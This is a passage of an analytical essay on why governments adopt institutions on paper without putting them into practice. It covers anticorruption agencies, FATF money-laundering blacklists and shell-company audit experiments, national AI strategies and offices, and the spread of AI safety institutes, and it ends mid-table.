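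Pritchett and colleagues suggest that donors pay for results instead. Under a proposal called Cash on Delivery, a donor and a government agree on a target, the government pursues it however it likes, and the donor pays once a third party has verified the progress. A government would then get no money for an agency that only looked like a working one. Terence Wood, a former New Zealand aid worker, objected in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011) that leaders of the worst-governed countries may be unable to improve things even if they want the money, so the neediest countries would get the least aid. The donor would also have to measure corruption, which is difficult. Paying for each conviction, for example, would encourage agencies to prosecute junior clerks or members of the political opposition.

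### Copying as a first step

Philipp Krause's *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013), a paper for the Overseas Development Institute, replied that governments often copy each other and benefit from it. Japan in the late nineteenth century took its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia. Sweden's budget reforms in the 1990s grew out of its own fiscal history, but Swedish officials also studied their European neighbours to avoid being grouped with Italy in a ranking. Krause argues that imitating a good performer is a sensible way to begin because nobody knows exactly why a foreign institution works. The government then has to adapt what it copied, which takes years of work that consultants can't do for it.

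Krause also argues that copying insincerely can make sense for governments. If donors offer cheap loans to any country with a certain kind of plan, writing the plan is easier than raising taxes. But he considers it dangerous when the state is too fragmented to act as a single body and foreign advisers design and carry out the reform, which he calls institutional ventriloquism. In a study he worked on, seven of eight post-conflict countries tried to introduce multi-year budgets, and only one succeeded.

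The two sides agree that donors should stop pushing the same model everywhere, but they disagree about whether copying is itself one of the things holding weak states back. Neither side's examples settle this, because Krause chose successful countries that already had capable governments, while Pritchett and colleagues chose vivid failures. Indonesia's KPK supports Krause, since it borrowed from Hong Kong's model and then convicted powerful people for years, though Indonesia in 2002 was a more capable state than Zambia.

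Following every agency for 15 or 20 years from its founding, including those that closed, would give better evidence. Researchers would record each year whether the agency charged members of the sitting government, how much of its budget came from domestic sources, and whether local officials had changed the original design to suit the country. If Krause is right, many copied agencies in reasonably coherent states should start out weak and improve as officials adapt them. If Pritchett and colleagues are right, most should stay weak through repeated relaunches, and those whose donors pay for visible reforms should do worse than similar agencies whose funding depends on results.

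The second comparison matters more, because slow progress alone would be consistent with both accounts. Ideally, donors would randomly choose which agencies to pay based on results, since otherwise they would probably pick the promising ones. The researchers would also have to record political attacks separately, or they would count an agency that worked for ten years before parliament cut its powers as one that had never developed.

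## Anti-money-laundering rules and the threat of blacklisting

Donors could pay a government to open an anticorruption agency, but could do little if the agency then did nothing. By contrast, a country that falls too far short of the international rules against money laundering (disguising the source of criminal money) can end up on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of it. If institutions exist only on paper because nobody punishes governments for it, governments should put these rules into practice much more often.

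The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of rich countries set up in 1989, writes the international rules against money laundering. It has about forty members, mostly large economies, and nine regional bodies extend its reach to more than 200 jurisdictions. Its 40 Recommendations to governments include making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and making sure the police can find out who really owns a company. The Recommendations are not a treaty, so the Task Force relies on mutual evaluations, in which experts from several governments examine another country and publish its grades.

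The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews countries with very poor grades more closely and may list them. A country on the grey list has agreed to an action plan and must report on its progress. For the few on the blacklist, such as Iran and North Korea, the Task Force asks governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures. By 2022, it had publicly named more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the necessary changes and left the process (FATF 2022).

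### Why small states adopted the rules

The first blacklist, in 2000, named 15 countries and territories. None was a member of the Task Force, and several were tiny island states. One was Niue, a Pacific island with about 2,000 people. In early 2001, two large American banks stopped transferring dollars there.

By 2008 more than 170 countries had adopted much the same anti-money-laundering rules. Jason Sharman, a political scientist, asked in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008) why so many developing countries had done so. The rules were expensive for a small state, many of these countries had no obvious need for them, and there was hardly any evidence that they reduced crime. Sharman concluded that governments adopted the rules because they feared the blacklist, wanted to copy respectable countries, or, in the case of offshore financial centres, were competing to look clean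 to investors, rather than because they had weighed the benefits. The blacklist made copying more urgent because looking like a proper financial centre was now worth money.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, explained that a blacklist could work even without official penalties because banks and investors treat it as information about risk and may lend less to the countries on it. Listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than similar unlisted countries. According to UCLA's summary of her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in listed countries lobby for new laws, presumably to get their foreign business back.

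Researchers disagree about how much money a listing drives away. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reported results that cast doubt on the market explanation, as some earlier findings had. Governments may be reacting to embarrassment, or to expected losses that never come. Either way, the threat could get laws passed, but a new law on terrorist financing doesn't show that anyone applies it.

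### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no staff or products and exists to hold bank accounts and property. Most are legal, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is very useful to a money launderer. Under the Task Force's rules, the firms that set up these companies should therefore check who their customers are. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to find out whether the firms do this.

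The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and in 2011 and 2012 sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. They found the firms mainly through internet searches, and nearly half were American. Each consultant said he wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. In most versions of the email, he asked what identity documents the firm would need.

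The researchers assigned different versions at random. In the basic version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In other versions, the customer mentioned the Task Force's rule, warned of penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he came from a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

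A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, and partially if it accepted an uncertified copy. In 48 percent of all replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for none at all. The table gives the main results outside the separate American sample, as shares of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | Emails | No identification needed | Certified identification needed | No reply |
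|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mentions the rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Warns of penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Telling firms about the rule did not make them follow it, even when the message warned of penalties. Firms are supposed to check risky customers more closely, yet they offered an anonymous company to the apparently corrupt official about as often as to the Norwegian. They were more careful with the possible terrorist, though mostly by not replying.

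Fewer firms asked for certified documents when they were offered extra payment, which Findley and colleagues took as a sign that money encourages firms to break the rule. But fewer firms also offered to sell a company without asking for any documents, so the extra money may have scared off some that would otherwise have done so.

The many unanswered emails are hard to interpret, because a firm might ignore a customer it finds suspicious. The researchers therefore sent the silent firms a harmless question, asking whether they were still in business. Hardly any answered that either, so most were probably not screening anyone.

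In the separate American sample of 1,722 firms, only ten asked for certified identification. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* (Zimmerman) reports that 11.1 percent of the basic emails drew an offer that required no identification. The share was 9.8 percent when the email mentioned the Task Force, and 7.6 percent when it said that the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, enforced disclosure. American firms already had reason to fear the tax authority, but many had probably never heard of the Task Force. A later survey found that about 70 percent of firms did not know of the global standards.

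### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Tax havens have a reputation for selling secrecy, and they made up much of the first blacklist. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared how firms in different kinds of country answered the basic email. The rich countries here are OECD members.

| Where the firm was | Emails | No identification needed | Uncertified | Certified | Refused | No reply |
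|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 299 | 4% | 16% | 40% | 6% | 35% |
| Rich countries | 284 | 14% | 15% | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Developing countries | 474 | 8% | 18% | 10% | 13% | 51% |

On these figures, a customer would have to email about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer of an anonymous company, but only about seven in rich countries. Allred and colleagues had expected havens to comply more, because they depend on selling companies and a blacklisting would hurt them badly. Several places that license and inspect these firms had near-perfect records. The United States did not license them, so American firms that asked for no identification were often breaking no American law. The United States had failed at an earlier step, by not putting into its own law a standard it had helped to write.

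This is the best evidence that the threat changed practice as well as laws, since firms complied most in the places under the most pressure. But the countries compared also differ in other ways. A firm in the Cayman Islands may comply more because it regularly sells companies to foreigners and knows which documents to request, while a lawyer in Ohio may get one such inquiry a year.

The Task Force's own grades would not have revealed this pattern. Allred and colleagues compared the grades on three relevant Recommendations with what firms did. The grades on two of them predicted almost nothing about firms' behavior, and the grade on the third, which covers company ownership, explained less than 4 percent of the variation in it.

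### Separate grades for laws and results

Since 2013 evaluators have given each country two sets of grades. Technical compliance grades measure whether the country has the laws, regulations and powers that each of the 40 Recommendations requires. Effectiveness grades measure how far it achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting launderers and preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. Both scales have four levels, and the top two count as a pass. FATF published the average pass rates for the 120 countries evaluated by the end of 2021.

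| | Laws (technical compliance) | Results (effectiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other countries | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

None of the institutions in the earlier cases has an official measure that compares adoption with practice this directly. Compliance on laws had been only 36 percent in 2012, so governments changed their laws a great deal in a decade. On company ownership, 52 percent of countries had adequate laws and 9 percent were effective. According to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022*, the regional body for much of Europe also found that its own countries had excellent grades on legislation but were only moderately effective.

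The true gap is probably somewhat smaller. FATF used updated grades for laws, which countries can improve after their evaluation, but the grades for results date from the evaluation itself. On the Recommendation about assessing risk, updates alone raised the pass rate from 51 to 75 percent. A "moderate" grade for results also counts as a fail, even though it means a country has achieved the outcome to some extent.

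Members did only slightly better than other countries on laws but three times as well on results. That fits Meyer and colleagues' expectation that practice lags most where money and trained people are scarce. But even the members, which wrote the rules and include the world's richest states, failed more than half the outcomes, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

A country can now come under review for its results alone, for instance if it fails nine of the 11 outcomes and gets the lowest grade on at least two. The average non-member country fails nine or ten. The Task Force can't credibly threaten all these countries at once, and gives priority to those with larger financial systems.

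When FATF lists a country, it can ask for more than laws. FATF's *Increased monitoring June 2022* (2022) put Gibraltar on the grey list even though Gibraltar had been correcting the gaps in its legislation. It also told the Cayman Islands to show that they were prosecuting every type of money laundering and that courts were imposing serious penalties. Both were off the list within two years. These demands do affect practice, but the kind of practice that evaluators can count. A government that wants to get off the list quickly has reason to produce prosecutions whether or not they deter money laundering.

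### Ten years and many laws later

Findley, Gullo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails (*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022). Many countries had tightened their laws on company ownership since the first round. Yet the share of emails that produced an offer that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share of firms asking for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent.

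Practice probably changed little between the two rounds, even though the number of laws grew. Refusals and requests for certified documents together came to about 20 percent of emails in both rounds. Findley and colleagues suggest that practice may have got worse, but refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, and a refusal also leaves the customer without an anonymous company. The mix of firms had also changed, which is another reason not to conclude that practice got worse.

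One popular reform in those years was a public register of company owners. Britain did not check what people entered in its register, and one entry listed "Jesus Christ" as an owner living in "Heaven". Britain began to require owners to verify their identity only in November 2025, nine years after the register opened. Identity checks can also miss nominees, stand-ins whose names appear on the record in place of the owners'. In the World Bank's *Signatures for Sale* (2022), firms offered, unprompted, to arrange a nominee in 14 percent of their replies.

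The threat has the least force against the largest economies. In 2016 the Task Force gave the United States its lowest grade on company ownership but did not list it. Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and in 2024 the Task Force raised the grade to "largely compliant". In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from this requirement.

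### Effects on crime and on bank customers

The pressure did create working organisations. Nearly every country now has a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives and analyses banks' reports of suspicious payments. The units' international association grew from 13 members in 1995 to 165 in 2020, and FATF credits the units with helping the police investigate organised crime.

Nobody has shown that there is less laundering as a result. The United Nations drugs office estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about 2.7 percent of world output in 2009 and that authorities had seized less than 1 percent of the money. That was a rough figure for one year, and no reliable series shows a trend. FATF found in 2022 that countries still recovered only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds and often prosecuted simple cases in which a criminal had laundered his own money. A high effectiveness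 grade reflects evaluators' judgement of how well a system works and does not measure how much dirty money gets through. The rules could therefore be a case of means-ends decoupling even where governments apply them.

The harms are easier to see. Banks face large fines if they handle criminal money, and they earn little from small customers in risky places, so many close the accounts. In 2013 Barclays said it would stop serving Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil went to court and won a delay. People who lose a service like this may send cash with a courier instead, and no bank will report that payment.

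## National AI strategies and committees

Governments have adopted AI strategies quickly, although no international body blacklists countries that lack one. UNESCO, the OECD and other promoters of AI policy can persuade governments, advise them and find donors to pay for the advice, much as UNESCO did with science councils in the 1960s. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and found 95 strategies as of the end of 2025, with another 30 in preparation.

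The count included only documents that dealt solely with AI and covered the whole country. Such a strategy sets out what the government wants from AI, such as more research or better public services, and often promises a committee or office to carry it out. Setting up that body takes more money and staff than publishing the strategy, so it is a better place to look for decoupling, where governments adopt something on paper but not in practice.

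### Who promotes AI policy

In May 2019 the OECD adopted principles for trustworthy AI, and the G20 drew its own guidelines from them a few weeks later. The OECD also runs an online policy observatory where officials can look up what other governments have done. Governments supply part of the contents. For example, a national contact point added the text of the entry on the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), and an OECD analyst updated it.

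UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a voluntary Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. States apply it themselves, and UNESCO asks them to report regularly on their progress, according to Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021). Members also asked for a way to assess how prepared they were, and in December 2022 UNESCO launched a questionnaire and procedure called the Readiness Assessment Methodology.

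By November 2025, UNESCO had completed or was still carrying out these assessments in more than 70 countries (UNESCO, 2025). Outside donors pay for most of them. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded 15 (including six in its latest round), the Japanese government 24 and the European Commission 18, which makes 57 if no country appears twice. The UN Development Programme has a separate series. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 completed assessments, with ten more under way.

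Regional organisations offer templates too. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries have regional strategies. According to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), small island states and other countries with little capacity depend heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional bodies. Some advisers also help draft the strategies. The United Nations University's report on its AI network lists "substantive contributions" to Cambodia's strategy for 2025 to 2030.

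Counts of countries with a national AI strategy vary by source. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, from a South African think tank, counts 73 among the 135 countries it studied. Adoption dates can also be unclear. Ghana's strategy is dated October 2022, but the government launched it a year later and the cabinet approved it only in February 2026. Committees are even harder to count because governments give this work to councils, ministries, agencies and temporary task forces.

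### A readiness assessment in Chile

Chile adopted a national AI policy in 2021, before UNESCO assessed the country. The McGovern Foundation paid for the assessment as part of a project that also covered Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. UNESCO worked on Chile's assessment for about a year with the Chilean government and a consultancy called Foresight.

The method covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure. For each area, the team collects facts such as what the country spends on research and how many people have internet access. It also holds a national consultation with AI experts and other interested groups. In Chile the team found that ministries had trouble coordinating data sharing and that the government had no policy on AI and the environment.

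To address the gaps, UNESCO's team advised Chile to prioritise data protection and cybersecurity laws, write AI strategies for municipalities, and retrain workers, according to indicelatam.cl. It also proposed a specialised body to oversee the national AI policy, check that the policy fitted existing law, and suggest better regulation. UNESCO then published the report in its online observatory.

Chile passed a cybersecurity law and a data protection law in 2024, but its Congress had been working on the data protection bill since 2017, so UNESCO can't take much credit for it. The government's AI bill of May 2024 is a closer match. It provided for an advisory council on AI and made the new data protection agency responsible for enforcement. But Chile had another obvious model, the European Union's AI Act, which also sorts AI systems by risk.

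These reports are more candid than the ones UNESCO's advisers wrote for African governments in the 1960s and 1970s, which rarely criticised the host government and which UNESCO mostly kept private. UNESCO now publishes, for example, that Indonesia spends only 0.2 percent of GDP on research and that 17 percent of rural Kenyans have internet access, compared with 44 percent in cities. Journalists and opposition politicians can use such figures. But UNESCO still reports its own reach as the number of countries it is assessing, which doesn't show whether a government acted on the advice.

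### A council in Egypt and an office in Rwanda

Egypt's prime minister created a National Council for Artificial Intelligence by decree in 2019, two years before UNESCO's Recommendation. The communications minister chairs it, and its members come from ministries, universities and companies. The communications ministry publicises some of the council's meetings. The council produced a strategy in 2021, a charter for responsible AI in 2023 and a second strategy in January 2025.

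The council therefore exists, meets and completes work. Its funding is harder to follow because Egypt pays for its AI strategy out of the budgets of existing programmes, as Paul Kimumwe of the digital rights organisation CIPESA explains in a review of African AI policies. The council's best-known decisions are documents, so to find out whether they changed anything, a researcher would have to check what other ministries do, such as whether they test an AI system for errors before buying it, and whether they did so before 2019.

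Rwanda's Responsible AI Office had not opened three years after the cabinet approved its founding policy in April 2023, according to Chowdhury and Das (2026) in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. The office has no statute of its own. It belongs to the Ministry of ICT and Innovation and is supposed to put the national policy into effect, while the utilities regulator writes ethical guidelines and the cybersecurity authority looks after data protection.

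Rwanda estimated that the whole policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, or an average of $15.3 million a year. By 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of the total. Because the policy began that year, a fairer comparison is with one year's average cost, and $1.2 million is about 8 percent of that. This is still very little, but a later figure would be more useful.

### Did international organisations cause the spread?

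Finnemore described UNESCO as a teacher that persuaded states to want science councils. J.P. Singh, who studies global governance at George Mason University, argues in the conference paper *The Missing Norm Champions* (2026) that AI agencies have spread in the developing world without any such "push" from international organisations.

The dates support Singh for the early adopters. Canada, China and Finland published strategies in 2017, before the OECD or UNESCO had agreed on any text. By the end of 2020, a year before UNESCO's Recommendation, 49 countries had a strategy, and by the end of 2022, 68 did. UNESCO launched its readiness assessments only in December 2022, so about 70 percent of the 95 countries had a strategy before an assessment could have prompted it.

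The later adopters are a different group, with emerging economies accounting for more than half of the strategies that governments adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report gives technical assistance an important role in this spread but does not measure it. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with UNESCO and GIZ, Germany's development agency. In Bangladesh, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out a few months before the government's new AI policy. These governments might still have acted alone, but they seem to have had at least some outside encouragement.

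Companies also promote national AI strategies. Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 strategy, and Chowdhury and Das report that a Google paper guided the strategy towards cloud computing, which Google sells. UNESCO, by contrast, had no comparable commercial interest in how many scientists sat on a research council.

Singh's other evidence comes from the wording of the strategies. *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, by Singh, Dua and Shehu, uses topic modelling, in which a program looks for words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates each topic's share of a document. The results depend on settings such as the number of topics, so the researchers ran thousands of models and kept the topics that appeared repeatedly.

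They then compared documents using Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical mixes of topics and 1 for two that share none. The calculation multiplies the two documents' shares of each topic, takes the square root of each product, and adds up the results. It then subtracts the sum from 1 and takes the square root again. Suppose one strategy is 64 percent about competitiveness and 36 percent about ethics, and another is the reverse. Each topic gives √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, and the sum is 0.96. The distance is √0.04, or 0.2, so the two strategies are fairly close even though their priorities are reversed.

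Singh summarised the findings in an Arab News column, *AI's shadow global governance*. Strategies from EU countries resemble each other, as do those from Latin America, while those of China and the United States are each distinct. Most documents from multilateral organisations do not resemble national strategies. The exceptions are the EU and the World Bank, whose approach has much in common with that of many developing countries.

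This is weaker evidence against international influence than it seems. UNESCO could persuade a government to found an AI council, and the council could then write a strategy mostly about farming, which the model would score as having little in common with UNESCO's documents. Singh acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that the World Health Organization's papers should be compared with national plans for AI in health because the organization writes only about health. The World Bank is also an exception, since it lends to the countries whose strategies resemble its documents, though the Bank may have been learning from them.

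### What the strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies, including updated versions, and coded them by hand for the presence or absence of particular goals, methods and principles.

| Element | Strategies, of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
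| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Fewer than 30 strategies included plans for public consultations or concentrated on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts the language of ethics without commitments to match. Meyer and his colleagues would expect this pattern, in which the general principle appears nearly everywhere and the demanding parts are much rarer. But four in five governments wrote that they wanted to lead in AI, which they can't all do. That seems to reflect economic rivalry more than deference to UNESCO, and rivalry can also produce similar documents.

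African strategies matched their regional template most closely. Only two goals in the national texts were missing from the African Union's strategy. Faveri and Bhasin leave the causes to future research, but suggest that governments with few AI specialists borrowed heavily from the regional document. The African Union's drafters could also have borrowed from national strategies, because Egypt, Rwanda, Ghana and others had written theirs before the African Union adopted its own in 2024.

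*Discursive framing and organizational venues* found that Nordic governments adopted the European Commission's framing of AI policy, but that their implementation varied with each country's existing organisations. An international body may well shape what a government writes while having little influence over what its ministries do next, and comparing policy texts alone would not show this.

### Offices that nobody has opened

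Chowdhury and Das, former civil servants from Bangladesh who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, checked whether four governments had set up the bodies they had promised. Their paper's title refers to laws, but most of the documents it covers are non-binding policies and strategies.

| Country | What the government promised | When | State of it in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | AI Ethics Council | 2020 | Does not exist |
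| Rwanda | Responsible AI Office | April 2023 | Not open |
| Ghana | Responsible AI Office | October 2023 | Does not exist |
| Bangladesh | Seven regulatory bodies | Early 2026 | Proposed |

Some of these cases are weaker than others because the delays are still short. Indonesia has had about six years to appoint a council. Ghana's office has been waiting since 2023, but its cabinet had approved the strategy only two months earlier. It is too early to fault Bangladesh for not opening bodies it has just proposed, though there are reasons to doubt that it will staff them properly. Its main government databases cannot exchange data, and Chowdhury and Das expect one of the new authorities to start with a dozen officials on loan, most of whom have never worked with machine learning.

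They blame a lack of capacity, not a lack of political will. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation in Indonesia, where the government was introducing facial recognition for the police, without a legal framework, while its ethics council existed only on paper. A government that can install such a system could presumably have found members for a council. Downs and colleagues would expect this difference, because facial recognition helps the government while the council might restrain it.

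Kimumwe found that most African governments with an AI strategy had not estimated what it would cost. Kenya estimated 152 billion shillings over five years, or about 30 billion a year, but its 2026/27 budget contained no dedicated money for the strategy. The entire allocation for information technology was 8.6 billion shillings, mostly for broadband, digital skills and moving government services online. The government may be counting on private investors and donors for the rest.

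Richer governments are also late. The EU's AI Act required member states to designate their enforcement authorities by August 2025, and only eight of the 27 had done so. These countries have experienced regulators, and the deadline was binding. A government's failure to open a planned office in the first year or two is therefore poor evidence that it never meant to.

### Scoring the policy and the practice separately

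The Global Center on AI Governance tried to measure the gap between policy and practice across many countries in its second Global Index on Responsible AI, published in July 2026. It hired a local researcher in each of 135 countries to collect evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. For each topic, such as children's rights or transparency, the researcher recorded whether the country had a framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) and, separately, whether anyone was carrying it out.

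There was evidence of implementation for 55 percent of the frameworks, and for 45 percent of those in the Global South. Governments there had been adding frameworks quickly. The average country covered 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition, but 78 percent of the frameworks were non-binding.

The gap between adoption and implementation varies widely by subject. In Africa, governments were implementing about 66 percent of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. These shares rest on small numbers, since the index found only 170 frameworks on the whole continent. The difference is plausible, though, because coding courses threaten nobody and donors like to fund them, while ethical oversight may stop a ministry from using a system it has already bought. Governments also seem reluctant to expose their own conduct. Only 18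 percent of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, and the researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries.

The 55 percent figure is a generous measure of practice, because the Center accepts a new institution, a budget or a consultation as evidence of implementation. A framework could therefore count as implemented because it created an AI committee, even if the committee never affects a decision. Many of UNESCO's science councils would also have met this standard.

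The index also found the opposite pattern in AI literacy, where 71 countries had a framework but 106 had some activity to promote it. At least 35 countries were therefore promoting AI literacy without a framework. Some of the 71 would surely have done so without one too, and in those countries the framework made little difference.

### Rankings that reward documents

Most rankings of national AI policy do not assess whether governments carry out their policies. Stanford HAI takes its map of strategies from the consultancy Oxford Insights and warns that the map records what governments have published and should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

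Oxford Insights also produces the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), which it describes as an authoritative reference for governments and international organisations. In several earlier editions, a country got full marks for "vision" if it had published a national AI strategy and half marks if it was preparing one. A minister could therefore raise the country's ranking by hiring a consultant to write a strategy. The index also covers many other things, such as skills and infrastructure, but those take years to improve.

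Readiness assessments can give credit in the same way. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, UNESCO's report, which it prepared with the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency, placed El Salvador among the region's leaders on readiness indicators and counted its data protection and cybersecurity laws in its favour. It is harder for outsiders to see whether officials enforce those laws, which is the problem Pritchett and colleagues found with aid donors.

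Chowdhury and Das think an unenforced policy is worse than no policy, because it leads citizens to believe they are protected and investors to believe there is a regulator. They don't show that anyone has been misled. The risk is plausible mainly where the policy creates a right to complain, since someone who is denied a loan because of a faulty algorithm may spend months trying to complain to an office that has not opened.

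### Regulators that already exist

A country without an AI office may still regulate AI. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks while the company made changes. Italy did not pass an AI law until September 2025, but its data protection authority had already constrained a leading AI company more than almost any AI committee has.

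Many African governments also rely on existing laws on data protection, communications and cybercrime. Kimumwe counts 40 African countries with data protection laws. But the regulators who apply them often lack secure funding and answer to political appointees, so they share some of the weaknesses of the AI offices they would stand in for. Rwanda's policy deliberately relies on existing bodies, so the closed office may matter less than it appears. That depends on whether the utilities regulator and the cybersecurity authority have done their parts.

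A plan can also build expertise before it changes anyone's conduct. Writing a strategy brings officials together with the few people in the country who understand the subject, and a readiness assessment may be the first time anyone has asked each ministry what AI it uses. UNDP argues that such assessments remain useful after ministries start buying AI systems, because they can show which risks and dependencies are emerging. Skills programmes, the part of African AI policy that governments most often implement, could in time supply the staff that the new offices lack. It would be a good sign if governments hired graduates of these programmes to check the AI systems that ministries buy. If the graduates go to private companies or abroad, the offices will still lack staff, even though the country has trained more people.

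## AI safety and security institutes

An AI safety institute needs engineers, computing power and access to private companies' systems to test advanced models. A government cannot supply these just by announcing an institute, so it is fairly easy to tell a working institute from one that exists only on paper. It is much harder to tell whether the working institutes make AI safer.

### From a British taskforce to a network of ten

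Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together because they were similar. All were technical bodies inside government that concentrated on testing advanced models, and none had any power to regulate.

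At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to support such institutes and link them together. Some governments gave the role to an existing body. Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre, a research centre founded in 2022, and the EU chose its AI Office, whose main job is to enforce the AI Act. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit more than 100 days after its launch, while the American institute had filled its equivalent post within 74 days.

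Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), covers research, testing, guidance and inclusion. In each area, the members qualified their plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". For instance, they may share the results of domestic tests, but only "as appropriate". Linos and Pegram found that authoritarian governments neglected the flexibly worded tasks of human rights commissions. Most of the network's members are democracies, but this wording would make it hard to show that any of them had failed to do its part.

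In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members finished their first joint guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, about 20 months after the network's launch. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable and getting a model to perform at its best, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

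### Who drove the spread

UNESCO taught governments to want science councils, but no international organisation did the same for AI safety institutes. Britain designed the model and promoted it at a summit it hosted. South Korea and France then hosted summits too. Britain also helped set up many of the later institutes, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) cites China's counterpart as evidence that ideas about AI safety can reach a very different political system without a treaty or a formal international body.

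This looks like imitation of a leading state, one of the routes to isomorphism that DiMaggio and Powell described. But an institute costs far more than a strategy, and institutes have spread much less. Ninety-five countries had a national AI strategy by the end of 2025, while the network still has its ten founding members and only a few other institutes, such as India's, exist outside it.

It is also hard to say which governments needed an institute. Most members have no frontier developer at home, so they may have joined for appearances, but they may well want to know what American models can do, since their banks and hospitals use them. Finnemore's evidence left a similar doubt about which governments needed a science council.

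Germany signed the Seoul agreement in May 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to found an institute until 8 June 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as carrying out the Seoul commitment, but that commitment alone does not explain why Germany waited two years. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the subject got wider attention in Germany during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, against the country's banks. Germany probably took the design from abroad and acted on it when the threat seemed real.

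### Working bodies and names

The table compares six of these bodies. The figures come from different years, and "unclear" means only that reliable public information is hard to find.

| Country | Staff | Budget | Power over developers | Access before release | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Dozens of researchers (2024) | £100m at the start | None | Voluntary | Yes |
| United States | About a dozen (2024) | $10m for 2024/25 | None | Voluntary agreements | Yes |
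| Singapore | Unclear | S$50m in 2022, for the original centre | None | Unclear | Yes, some jointly |
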